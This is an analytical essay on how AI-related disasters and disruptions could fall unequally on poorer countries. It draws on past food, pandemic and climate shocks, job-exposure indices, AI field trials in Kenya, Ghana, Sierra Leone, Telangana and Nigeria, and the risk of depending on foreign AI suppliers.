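The war went on for much longer than nine months, but world hunger did not rise. In 2023, the FAO's central estimate was that 735 million people had been undernourished in 2022, about 4 million fewer than in 2021. Later editions show further falls in 2023 and 2024. Deng and colleagues were comparing the war with a world at peace, which nobody can observe, so these figures don't strictly refute their forecast. But for them to be right, the number of undernourished people would have had to fall by about 70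 million in a single year if Russia had not invaded, while many countries were still recovering from the pandemic. Their model also started from only about 220 million undernourished people, less than a third of the FAO's figure.

Wheat prices peaked in the spring of 2022 and then fell. Ukraine resumed shipping grain across the Black Sea in August, under an agreement brokered by the United Nations and Türkiye, and farmers elsewhere grew more. Deng and colleagues had anticipated part of this recovery. In their scenarios lasting into 2023, extra harvests in other countries reduced the rise in hunger from 30% to 2–3%.

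Predictions about who would suffer were more accurate. Hunger fell in Asia and Latin America in 2022, but about 11 million more people were undernourished in Africa. Drought, debt and local wars contributed to that increase, so Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains only part of it.

Governments can also make such a shock worse by protecting their own consumers. *Impact of the Ukrainian crisis on the global food security* (2023) models the wheat trade as a network and attributes most of the losses in the hardest-hit countries to indirect trade restrictions. Fourteen countries in the network buy wheat only through intermediaries, so they could lose supplies without having traded with Ukraine.

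### Covid-19

Covid-19 did not kill a consistently larger share of the population in poorer countries, although most people in 2019 would have expected a pandemic to do so. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. It divided these deaths by national income as follows, with each group's approximate share of the world's population for comparison.

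| Income group | Share of population | Share of excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 15% |
| Upper-middle | 32% | 28% |
| Lower-middle | 43% | 53% |
| Low | 9% | 4% |

The poorest countries had less than half the deaths their population would suggest. India accounts for the high figure among lower-middle-income countries. It had an estimated 4.7 million excess deaths, a number its government disputes. Without India, the death rate in that group was close to that of rich countries.

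The main reason is age. Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people than to young ones, and the median age is about 19 in Africa and about 42 in Europe. Africa's young population masked the effect of weak health care on its death rate. In 2022 a review by the economist Andrew Levin and colleagues found that an infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as someone of the same age in a rich country. Peru, which had an older population than most African countries and very few intensive-care beds, had one of the highest death rates in the world.

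Poor records are another possible explanation, since many African countries don't register most deaths and the World Health Organization had to estimate their totals with a model. But low-income countries' share of deaths would have to more than double to match their share of the population.

Vaccines did reach richer countries first, as expected. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020. Ghana received the first shipment from COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, in late February 2021. By the end of that year, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with about one in ten in low-income countries. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, and that about 600,000 more, or 3% of that number, would have been prevented if every country had reached the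 World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. The delay would have killed many more people if the populations of the less-vaccinated countries had been older.

Government support was just as unequal. By the autumn of 2021, according to the IMF, advanced economies had committed about 12% of GDP to extra spending and tax relief, emerging economies about 6% and low-income countries about 3%. Because these are shares of GDP, the gap in dollars per person was far wider. Rich governments could borrow cheaply to pay people to stay at home, while a street trader in Lagos who stayed at home might have nothing to eat. The World Bank estimated that the pandemic pushed about 70 million people into extreme poverty in 2020. The National Academies add that food prices rose, which hurt low-income households most.

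### A warming climate

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) repeats the common claim that climate change is hardest on the people who did least to cause it. The best-known attempt to measure the effect on national incomes is a 2019 study by the climate scientist Noah Diffenbaugh and the economist Marshall Burke. The study relied on earlier work that compared each country's economic growth in warm years with its own growth in cool years, which avoids blaming heat for everything that makes hot countries poor. Economies grew fastest at an average temperature of about 13°C, so an unusually warm year tended to help Norway and hurt India.

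Diffenbaugh and Burke used climate models to estimate how each country would have grown without global warming. They found that warming had left India about 31% poorer in 2010 than it would otherwise have been, and Norway about 34% richer. The gap in income per person between the richest and poorest tenths of the world's population, grouped by country, was about 25% larger than without warming. Inequality between countries still fell over the period, mainly because Asia grew so fast, but it probably fell more slowly than it would have in a stable climate.

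These large figures depend on whether an economy recovers from a hot year. If each hot year reduces output by 1%, an economy that catches up the following year is never more than 1% behind, while one that never catches up is 26% poorer after thirty hot years. Diffenbaugh and Burke's method lets losses accumulate. The economists Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested 800 versions of the relationship between temperature and output in 2021 and found that they could not settle the question with the available data. So warming has probably widened the gap between hot and cool countries, but nobody knows by how much.

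The National Academies cite early estimates that the 2022 floods in Pakistan covered 4 million hectares of farmland and may have destroyed more than 40% of the country's food crops. Damage and lost output came to about $30 billion, or 8% of GDP, above the 5% threshold that Ireri and colleagues propose for a severe AI risk. Donors pledged about $9 billion for reconstruction, mostly in loans.

### What would carry over to an AI disaster

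Many poor countries import most of their food or fuel, have little money or grain in reserve, and have to wait for medicines made elsewhere. Each of these weaknesses made at least one of the disasters above worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two ways AI could contribute to similar disasters, by helping to escalate a military confrontation or by speeding up dangerous biological research.

The results for nuclear war apply most directly to AI. If an AI system's bad advice led two governments to launch their nuclear missiles, cities would burn and the same countries would run out of food as in a nuclear war with any other cause. A smaller war that closed ports or cut off fertilizer would probably raise prices briefly, as in the shock of 2022, and the poorest importers would be least able to afford the increase.

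The closest evidence on the effects of a cyberattack is a second scenario by Jehn and colleagues, in which electricity grids fail around the world and factories stop making fuel, fertilizer and pesticides. They name a coordinated cyberattack and an extreme pandemic as possible causes. Most countries lose 20–30% of their wheat imports, though some in Africa and Europe lose 40–60%. The harm is more evenly spread than in a nuclear winter, and yields fall most on the intensive farms of richer countries, since farmers who have never been able to afford fertilizer don't depend on it. But this is an extreme case, because few attacks could stop industry everywhere for more than a year, and the model covers only crops and trade. A narrower attack could be worse for a poorer country. Kenyans make a large share of their everyday payments through one mobile-money service, M-Pesa, and many of them have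 no bank account to use instead.

The record of Covid-19 could be most misleading as a guide to another pandemic. Poor countries' young populations protected them from that virus, but an engineered one might kill people of any age. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults, and its death rates varied more than thirtyfold between places, with poorer places generally faring worse. In 2006 the health researcher Christopher Murray and colleagues applied those rates to the modern world and estimated that a similar virus would kill about 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. Medicine has improved since 1918, but the improvements would mostly help people with access to care. AI might also help scientists design a vaccine faster, but in 2021 poor countries were short of doses of vaccines that already existed.

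## Estimates of which jobs are exposed

Job loss is one of the few harms from AI that researchers have estimated by the same method for rich and poor countries. Gill's claim that poorer countries have less to fear is based on indices of job exposure, which estimate the share of jobs whose tasks AI could do or assist.

### How researchers build an index

The World Bank's figures rely on an index by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, and NASK, a Polish research institute. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a joint ILO and World Bank study, describe how it works:

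1. The index's developers took nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. Using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and AI models, they scored how easily generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could automate each task.
2. For each occupation, they calculated the average score of its tasks and how much the scores varied.
3. They sorted occupations by these two numbers. If nearly all the tasks score high, AI could replace the worker (automation). If only some do, AI is more likely to help a worker who still does the rest (augmentation).
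4. To compare countries, researchers add up the share of each country's workers in each category.

Suppose a data clerk's four tasks score 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. The scores average 0.65 and vary little, so the job counts as open to automation. A shop manager's tasks might score 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These scores average 0.45 but vary widely, so the job counts as open to augmentation. If clerks make up 8% of workers in one country and 2% in another, they add eight percentage points to the first country's automation figure and two to the second's.

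The scores are the same in every country, on the assumption that a bookkeeper in Accra does the same work as one in Warsaw. Gmyrek and colleagues tested this assumption with skills surveys from 46 countries. They found that, within the same occupation, people in poorer countries use computers less and do less analytical and more manual work than people in rich countries. When they adjusted for these differences, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking of countries by job exposure, while Japan and Singapore rose. The standard index therefore probably overstates job exposure in poorer countries, which strengthens Gill's case.

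But the adjustment is rough. Many of the surveys from developing countries date from 2012 to 2016 and cover only cities. The researchers inferred how analytical people's work was from their answers about computers, because many had skipped other questions. A clerk who kept paper records in 2013 may well use a laptop now. The study also doesn't recalculate how many jobs could be automated, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

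Data are scarcest for the poorest countries. The study covers 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers, but not China. Where a country had no detailed employment data, the researchers used average scores from a similar country. Other indices have a similar weakness, since most use American job descriptions. The World Bank notes that the common indices agree closely, but they could all be wrong about work in Mali for the same reason.

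### The World Bank's two sets of figures

A World Bank (2026) press release gives the shares of jobs that generative AI could automate or make more productive. The last two rows of the table follow from those shares.

| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Open to automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Open to augmentation | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Total job exposure | 20.7% | 32.9% |
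| Jobs helped for each job threatened | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The last row of the table best supports Gill's optimism. In his foreword, however, he compares "less than a tenth" of jobs open to automation in developing economies with "more than a third" in high-income ones. The first figure fits the 4.5% in the table, but the second is more than twice the 14.2% listed for high-income countries. He seems to have compared automation alone in poorer countries with total exposure in rich ones, which is 32.9% in the table and 34% in an earlier ILO estimate. When both groups are measured the same way, rich countries have about three times the share of jobs open to automation, but only 1.6 times the total exposure.

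The totals also depend on how exposed an occupation must be to count. The World Bank counts roughly the top quarter of occupations as exposed. The IMF counted the top half in 2024, so its widely quoted estimates were much higher, at about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries.

Low- and middle-income countries can have more threatened jobs than high-income countries even if a smaller share of their jobs is threatened, because they have more people. According to UN DESA (2025), the United Nations' department for economic and social affairs, 84% of the world's working-age population lives in low- and middle-income countries. If the World Bank's shares hold for all workers and people are equally likely to have a job everywhere, about three in five of the threatened jobs are in those countries.

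So far, job advertisements fit the pattern in the table. In a World Bank analysis of 84 economies, advertisements for the jobs that AI can most easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release. The fall elsewhere was much smaller and not statistically significant. Poorer countries also use AI less, so their jobs may be safer only for now.

### Who is online

The number of jobs open to augmentation is less reassuring if the workers can't use AI. Gmyrek and colleagues combined the index with data on internet access in about fifty countries. They found that people whose jobs AI could automate are usually online, even in poor countries, while many of those it could help lack internet access. They conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption from AI sooner than the benefits.

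AI could help workers such as shop assistants, perhaps by keeping track of stock. Shop assistants make up 6.7% of workers in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau. Nearly all of those in Poland have internet access, but only 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau do. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI in some way, but only a tenth of the people who do them are online. By contrast, 72% of graduates in low-income countries who work in jobs open to automation are online.

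Lack of internet access is concentrated in the poorest countries. Across the whole sample, people without access hold 66.9 million (15%) of the 441.8 million jobs that AI could augment. The true gap is probably larger, because the poorest countries often lack good data and the surveys record only whether people have access, not whether their connection is fast or reliable enough for AI.

Internet access is a better guide to who could benefit from AI than to who could lose a job to it. A shop assistant needs a connection to use a chatbot, but a company can replace a bookkeeper with software whether or not the bookkeeper has internet at home. The finding about automation is still plausible, because AI can more easily take over office work that is already done on a computer.

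### How much worse a lost job would have to be

Fewer threatened jobs would not mean less harm if losing a job were much worse in a poor country. UN News (2025), reporting on the ILO index, warns that even small-scale automation could destabilize vulnerable industries where labour protections are weak. A simple calculation shows how much worse each loss would have to be. If the same fraction of threatened jobs disappears everywhere, the average harm per worker is equal when

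4.5% × loss per displaced worker in a poorer country = 14.2% × loss per displaced worker in a rich country.

The loss in the poorer country would therefore have to be about 3.2 times as large. A sensible measure is the uninsured loss, meaning the pay that a worker loses and nobody replaces, counted in months of former pay.

Suppose a German office worker is unemployed for six months and receives benefits worth 60% of her pay. She loses 2.4 months' pay. A worker elsewhere who is unemployed for six months without benefits loses six months' pay, or 2.5 times as much, which is below the break-even ratio of about 3.1. If both are unemployed for the same length of time, their losses reach that ratio only when benefits in the rich country replace at least 68% of pay, and American benefits typically replace less than half.

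But few people in poor countries can afford six months without work. According to UN DESA, most workers there earn what they can in informal jobs, with lower wages and almost no social protection. A displaced clerk might soon be selling phone credit for half her old pay. After about fifteen months, she would have lost 7.6 months' pay, 3.2 times as much as the German worker.

The comparison changes again if workers in rich countries also end up in worse jobs. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms earned an average of 25% less per year in the long term. A clerk whose pay is permanently halved loses twice that proportion. She would have to lose 79% of her pay to reach the break-even point.

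UN DESA's description may also be too bleak about the workers whom AI threatens most. Gmyrek and colleagues find that in poor countries these workers tend to be educated and to hold some of the better formal jobs, so they are more likely to have savings or severance pay. But their wages often support relatives and informal traders, who would get no compensation. Governments in poorer countries also have less money to help.

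The break-even point varies widely within the Global South. In low-income countries, less than 3% of jobs are open to automation, so each loss would have to be nearly five times as bad as in a rich country for the total harm to be equal. In upper-middle-income countries, about 10% of women's jobs and 6% of men's are open to automation, so each loss would have to be about twice as bad. On this measure, the poorest countries are the least exposed to automation, mainly because they have few office jobs.

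### Call centres and software in the Philippines and India

National averages don't show where AI could threaten a whole industry. In the Philippines, for example, the outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, bookkeeping and software, employs about 4% of workers and generates about 8% of GDP.

The Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing in early 2026. The Manila Bulletin (2026) reported in January that it employed 1.9 million people, 4% more than a year earlier. Call centres and related services, which many people expected AI to replace first, grew just as fast. They employed 1.68 million people in 2025 and expected to employ about 1.73 million in 2026, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026).

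In July 2026, IBPAP, the Philippine IT-BPM industry's association, cut its targets for 2028. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) gives the new range, and Zapanta's *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift* gives the original targets. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview*.

| | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
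|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.89 million | $40.3 billion | $21,300 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 million | $42.3 billion | $21,800 |
| 2028, original target | 2.5 million | $59 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new best case | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new worst case | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |

In the worst case, the industry would employ slightly fewer people in 2028 than in 2025 while earning 7% more. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* calls this growth without jobs. But revenue per worker is almost the same in the old and new targets, so the association cut its hiring plans because it expects foreign clients to send less work than it had hoped, or to pay less for it, rather than because it expects more revenue from each worker. It also blames foreign competition, and the original target may have been too ambitious, so AI explains only part of the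 change.

Under Philippine law, an employer that replaces these workers with labour-saving equipment must pay each of them at least one month's salary for every year of service. An agent with five years' service would get at least five months' salary, enough to make up for ten months in a job at half the pay. The 360,000 to 650,000 people whom the industry had planned to employ by 2028, but no longer expects to hire, would get nothing.

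Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks fears about AI are exaggerated. As Fortune reports, he argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, the effect should appear first in India and the Philippines. Instead, unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines between 2021 and July 2026, and from about 7% to 6% in India.

The growth of Philippine call centres supports his view, but unemployment is a poor test of it. The economy was still recovering from the pandemic in 2021. India's technology industry employs nearly 6 million people, only about 1% of the country's workers, so even a severe decline would barely affect the national unemployment rate. If displaced workers quickly take informal jobs, as UN DESA's description implies, unemployment figures would not include them.

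Hiring data are less encouraging. The World Bank reports that generative AI has reduced monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. Hiring overall slowed more at multinational companies than at local firms. The World Bank dates the 39% fall in outsourced jobs on one freelance platform to 2025, but Gmyrek and colleagues report it as an average decline after ChatGPT's launch. Total contract value fell by 48%. Freelance contracts are easier to end than agreements with a large call centre, so their decline may be an early sign of a wider one across the industry, or freelance work may simply be more vulnerable.

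### What the indices leave out

Exposure indexes count the jobs in a country but do not show who pays for them. An accountant in the Philippines who works for a Chicago bank counts the same as one who works for a Manila bank, although the Chicago bank may adopt AI years earlier. The indexes also leave out the fall in export prices that Korinek and Stiglitz describe.

The ILO index also leaves out robots. It covers only generative AI, so farming and most factory work score very low. A machinist in Dhaka could have a low score and still lose her job to a sewing robot in Europe.

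The indices also measure only jobs that already exist. In today's rich countries, office work helped many women enter paid employment and gave young people a start. Gmyrek and colleagues fear a "white-collar bypass", in which AI takes over this work before poorer countries have created many such jobs. An index could miss a lot in Kenya, where, according to the World Bank, finance, technology and professional services provided only 2% of the country's jobs but 19% of its growth between 2006 and 2019. The indices also leave out any new kinds of jobs that AI might create.

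Finally, the scores are already out of date. AI systems have become better at completing long series of tasks on their own since the developers published the index in 2025. As AI improves, tasks that now require a person may also score high, and jobs would then move from augmentation to automation. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank's report, says in the UN video *World Bank / World Development Report* (2026) that job disruption is "much less imminent" in developing countries, but better models could bring it sooner.

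They would also narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. If a quarter of the jobs now open to augmentation became open to automation, the share of jobs open to automation would rise to about 8.6% in poorer countries and 18.9% in rich ones, and the break-even point would fall from 3.2 to 2.2. If all of them became open to automation, the break-even point would fall to 1.6, meaning a lost job would have to be only 60% worse in a poorer country for the average harm to be the same.

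## Field trials, usage data and dependence on foreign AI

Indices of job exposure estimate what AI could do to people's work, whereas field trials measure what it did for particular people. In these trials, researchers randomly pick some participants to receive a tool and compare them with the rest. Several trials in poorer countries bear on Gill's claim that these countries have a lot to gain from AI, and their results are more mixed than the World Bank's summaries suggest.

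### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of an AI assistant with 640 small business owners in Kenya, recruited through Facebook advertisements. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. About half received the assistant on WhatsApp. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others received standard business guides, which people rarely read. The assistant cost a few dollars per person, compared with hundreds for most business training.

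Over the next two months, the average effect on revenue and profit was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.06 standard deviations to a gain of 0.16. (A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average.) But among businesses that had been doing worse than the median, those whose owners had the assistant lost nearly 10% of their revenue or profit, while among the more successful half, they gained about 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the confidence interval for the gain included zero. The World Bank's overview says the app benefited only businesses that were already doing well, but doesn't mention that the others did worse.

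The difference between the weaker and more successful owners seemed to come from which suggestions they chose to follow. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues found that neither the owners' questions nor the AI's advice explained it. In 2024, they had thought that the weaker owners asked about harder problems, but they dropped this explanation from the version later published in a journal. In some examples, weaker businesses with the assistant offered discounts and advertised, while a more successful one found another source of power for blackouts. Discounts are easy to introduce, but they immediately cut the owner's margin.

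Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found the opposite pattern. They gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without AI. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education gained the most. One possible reason for the difference is that the researchers chose the problem for these participants, whereas the Kenyan shopkeepers had to decide which of their problems to tackle and then risk their own money on the answer.

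### Mathematics in Ghana and Sierra Leone

The tutoring system that Gill praises, Rori, teaches mathematics over WhatsApp. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested it in 11 Ghanaian schools. Pupils in five of them used Rori for two half-hour study periods a week. Between February and August 2023, their scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 points in the other six schools. This difference, 0.36 standard deviations, is the basis for Gill's figure of nearly a year's learning for as little as $5 per pupil.

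There are several reasons for caution:

- The pupils who used Rori also did an extra hour of mathematics a week, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of more practice.
- The main statistical test treated 477 pupils as independent, although the researchers had assigned whole schools. With only 11 schools, a few energetic teachers could have produced part of the difference.
- About 30% of the Rori pupils who took the first test missed the last one, compared with 20% of the others. The absent pupils had started with lower scores. If those in the Rori schools would also have improved less, their absence made Rori look better.
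- One of the authors works for Rising Academies, which created Rori and runs the schools.

Henkel and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. A much larger trial, with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils, should settle some of these doubts. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes the plan. (J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes.)

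A trial in Sierra Leone supports the same conclusion. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), it enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes and asked teachers to use Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils' results improved by 0.26 standard deviations. Google has a commercial interest in the result, but it registered its trial plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable findings.

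### Monsoon forecasts in Telangana

The World Bank says an AI weather forecasting system in the Indian state of Telangana saved some farmers as much as $560 each, net. The figure comes from a trial in 250 villages, reported in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025). According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, 497 households received a forecast in early May of when the monsoon would start, about 40 days ahead. Another 248 households received insurance that would pay out if the rains came late, and 495 received neither.

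The forecast was for an average year. That was bad news for the third of farmers who had expected an early monsoon and a long growing season, and good news for the third who had expected a late one. The table compares each group with farmers who received neither the forecast nor insurance.

| Farmers | Land cultivated | Net savings |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast worse than they expected | 22% less | $568 more |
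| Forecast as they expected | 4% less | $1 less |
| Forecast better than they expected | 15% more | $238 more |
| Insurance instead of a forecast | 12% more | $385 less |

The $560 therefore applies only to farmers who received bad news. They planted less, often ran other businesses and halved their debts. The average across the three forecast groups is about $270. In a later summary, J-PAL calls even the rise in savings only suggestive, and says severe floods made the effect on farm profits harder to measure. J-PAL gives more weight to food consumption, which rose by 7% per person. Burlig and colleagues found that profits rose most among the poorest farmers, unlike in the Kenyan trial.

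The Telangana forecast was also not AI in the usual sense. Elena Surovyatkina, who helped develop the method at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes it as an analysis of past observations using principles from statistical physics. The trial is good evidence that accurate forecasts help farmers. AI can produce accurate forecasts, but this trial did not test an AI forecast.

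In 2025, the Indian government texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers. In phone surveys afterwards, 31–52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The surveys had no comparison group, so they can't show whether those farmers were better off. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* reports that Telangana has since arranged for an outside research group to evaluate a newer AI forecasting service.

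### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

In health care, AI has changed what staff write and prescribe without clearly helping patients. The largest trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, took place in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had an AI assistant in their record system. ReachMD, a medical education service, reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others, which is not a meaningful difference. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, says the assistant was safe and improved clinical decisions.

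Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice at two Nigerian clinics in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after reading comments from an AI model. They liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who later read some of the notes preferred the revised plans. But doctors at the clinics who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. The study was small, with 28 health workers and 491 correctly randomised patients according to Sautmann's presentation of the results. Still, it gives a reason to distrust evaluations that only ask experts to grade an AI system's written answers.

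### What trials can say about catastrophe

Short trials mostly provide evidence about people's capacity to cope with disasters. A family with more food and less debt is more likely to get through a flood or a pandemic, so the Telangana result suggests that better information can reduce vulnerability. The Kenyan business trial suggests that AI can also increase vulnerability, since the owners who lost money probably had the least to spare. Better schooling might also help a country cope, but only years later.

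Trials are much less useful for measuring rare disasters. If something never happens in *n* independent cases, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of the 9,691 Kenyan patients had suffered a particular kind of fatal error, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 3,200. In a country with 50 million clinic visits a year, that would mean more than 15,000 deaths annually.

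A trial can also miss failures that affect everyone at once. If 497 households follow a wrong forecast, their neighbours' harvests are unaffected and food prices barely move, but if millions of farmers follow it, they may all plant the wrong crop in the same season. Without a shared forecast, farmers disagree about the monsoon, so some of their mistakes cancel out. The Potsdam forecast was right in each of the past ten years but in only about 73% of the past fifty when its developers tested it on old data. The trial took place in a year when the forecast was right. India's 2025 messages came from a different system and gave probabilities, which should make people less likely to plan everything around one date.

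### Who uses AI

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), but use is far lower in the Global South than in the North. World Bank figures for ChatGPT show the size of the gap in April 2025.

| Countries, by income | Share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
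|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

The gap across whole populations is wider, since fewer people in poorer countries are online. On the other hand, ChatGPT is not officially available in China, an upper-middle-income country where many people use Chinese systems. More than half of the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini were in developing countries in 2025, because most people live there. Both figures are old for a technology that spreads this fast.

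The gap in AI use between countries seems much smaller among businesses. In a World Bank survey, about one in five small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with one in four in the United States. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, while more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves. None of the six countries is among the world's poorest. The gap is wider for more complex uses of AI than for chatbots.

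Governments in the poorest countries buy little AI. The World Bank found 338 contracts for AI in government back offices across 19 low-income countries, about 18 per country, compared with 11,156 across 40 high-income countries, about 280 per country. Rich countries usually buy more of everything and publish more of their contracts, so the true gap may be smaller. Low use limits exposure in the strict sense for now, but it also leaves these governments without tools that could help in an emergency, such as flood warnings.

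### Who supplies it

According to the United Nations panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. By one count, American organisations produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese organisations 35 and the rest of the world 13. The panel concludes that most countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt.

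The trials above show how this dependence arises. The Kenyan business assistant needed OpenAI's model and Meta's WhatsApp, and Rori also runs on WhatsApp. Using existing products made both tools cheap, but companies in California could make decisions that change or end either tool.

Dependence is a vulnerability because a supplier can raise the price, alter the product or withdraw it. So far, the price of using advanced models has fallen considerably. Changes to the product are a less obvious problem. If a clinic has tested a model on its own patients and the developer replaces it with a new version, the test results may no longer apply.

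Most rich countries also depend on American AI, so unequal exposure comes from differences in countries' ability to bargain or pay for an alternative. The World Bank notes that countries in the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, have strong defence and trade ties with the United States. A country without such ties has less protection if the United States restricts access. Some developing countries do have leverage, since China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand are major exporters of the hardware that AI requires.

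### Nineteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement to give officials early access to new models, but Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

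People abroad who had built a service on either Anthropic model lost access to the model for 19 days and had no vote in the country that made the decision. They could switch to a less advanced model or another company's, so many probably suffered little more than inconvenience and the cost of adapting their software.

The damage from such an interruption depends on what people gave up when they adopted AI. Suppose that AI makes a call centre's agents 15% more productive and then disappears for 19 days. The agents return to their old way of working, and the centre loses about 0.7% of its annual output. If the centre had instead dismissed half of its agents and let software take their calls, it would lose about 2.6%, and perhaps some of its clients. At a hospital or payment system that depended on AI in the same way, the interruption could do far more harm in much less time.

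The power to withdraw a model can also protect people abroad. If a model turned out to help terrorists make a biological weapon, withdrawing it quickly would make everyone safer, including people in countries that had no part in the decision.

China may also restrict access. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Kenyan ministry, for example, might need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model on its own servers. The draft would thus affect some of the countries trying to become less dependent on foreign AI. It exempts technology that is already public, including open-source releases, and China's commerce ministry says most AI technology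 will remain free to export. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Ways to depend less

Poorer countries can't realistically build everything they need for AI themselves. Five American companies expect to spend over $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's GDP. Cheaper remedies for dependence on foreign AI protect against different threats.

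| Remedy | If a company raises its price or changes its model | If a foreign government cuts off a service | If a foreign government stops selling chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on local computers | Protects | Protects | Existing computers keep working |
| Several suppliers | Protects, if switching is easy | Protects only if another government controls the second supplier | No protection |
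| Small local models | Protects | Protects | Little effect, since many run on phones or laptops |
| Shared regional computing | Protects only if it runs open or local models | Protects only if it runs open or local models | Existing computers keep working |

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can take back a copy that a ministry already has. But the ministry must pay for computers and skilled staff, and the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. Future supply is also uncertain, since the World Bank reports that the share of notable new models with open weights has been falling since 2020.

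Open models also have weaker safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and block accounts. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot detect this or recall the copies. The danger comes from publishing the weights, so a tax office that uses an already public model adds almost nothing to it. But if poorer countries persuaded developers to publish more powerful models, they would reduce their dependence on foreign AI and also increase the risk of something that could hurt them badly, such as an engineered disease.

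Using several suppliers avoids that problem. If two suppliers each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If one government can cut off both suppliers, that chance could be close to 5%. For protection against this, a country may need one American and one Chinese supplier. The World Bank warns that products from different countries may not work together and may come with conflicting rules. It recommends contracts that let governments move their data to another provider, which costs little if officials insist on it before they sign.

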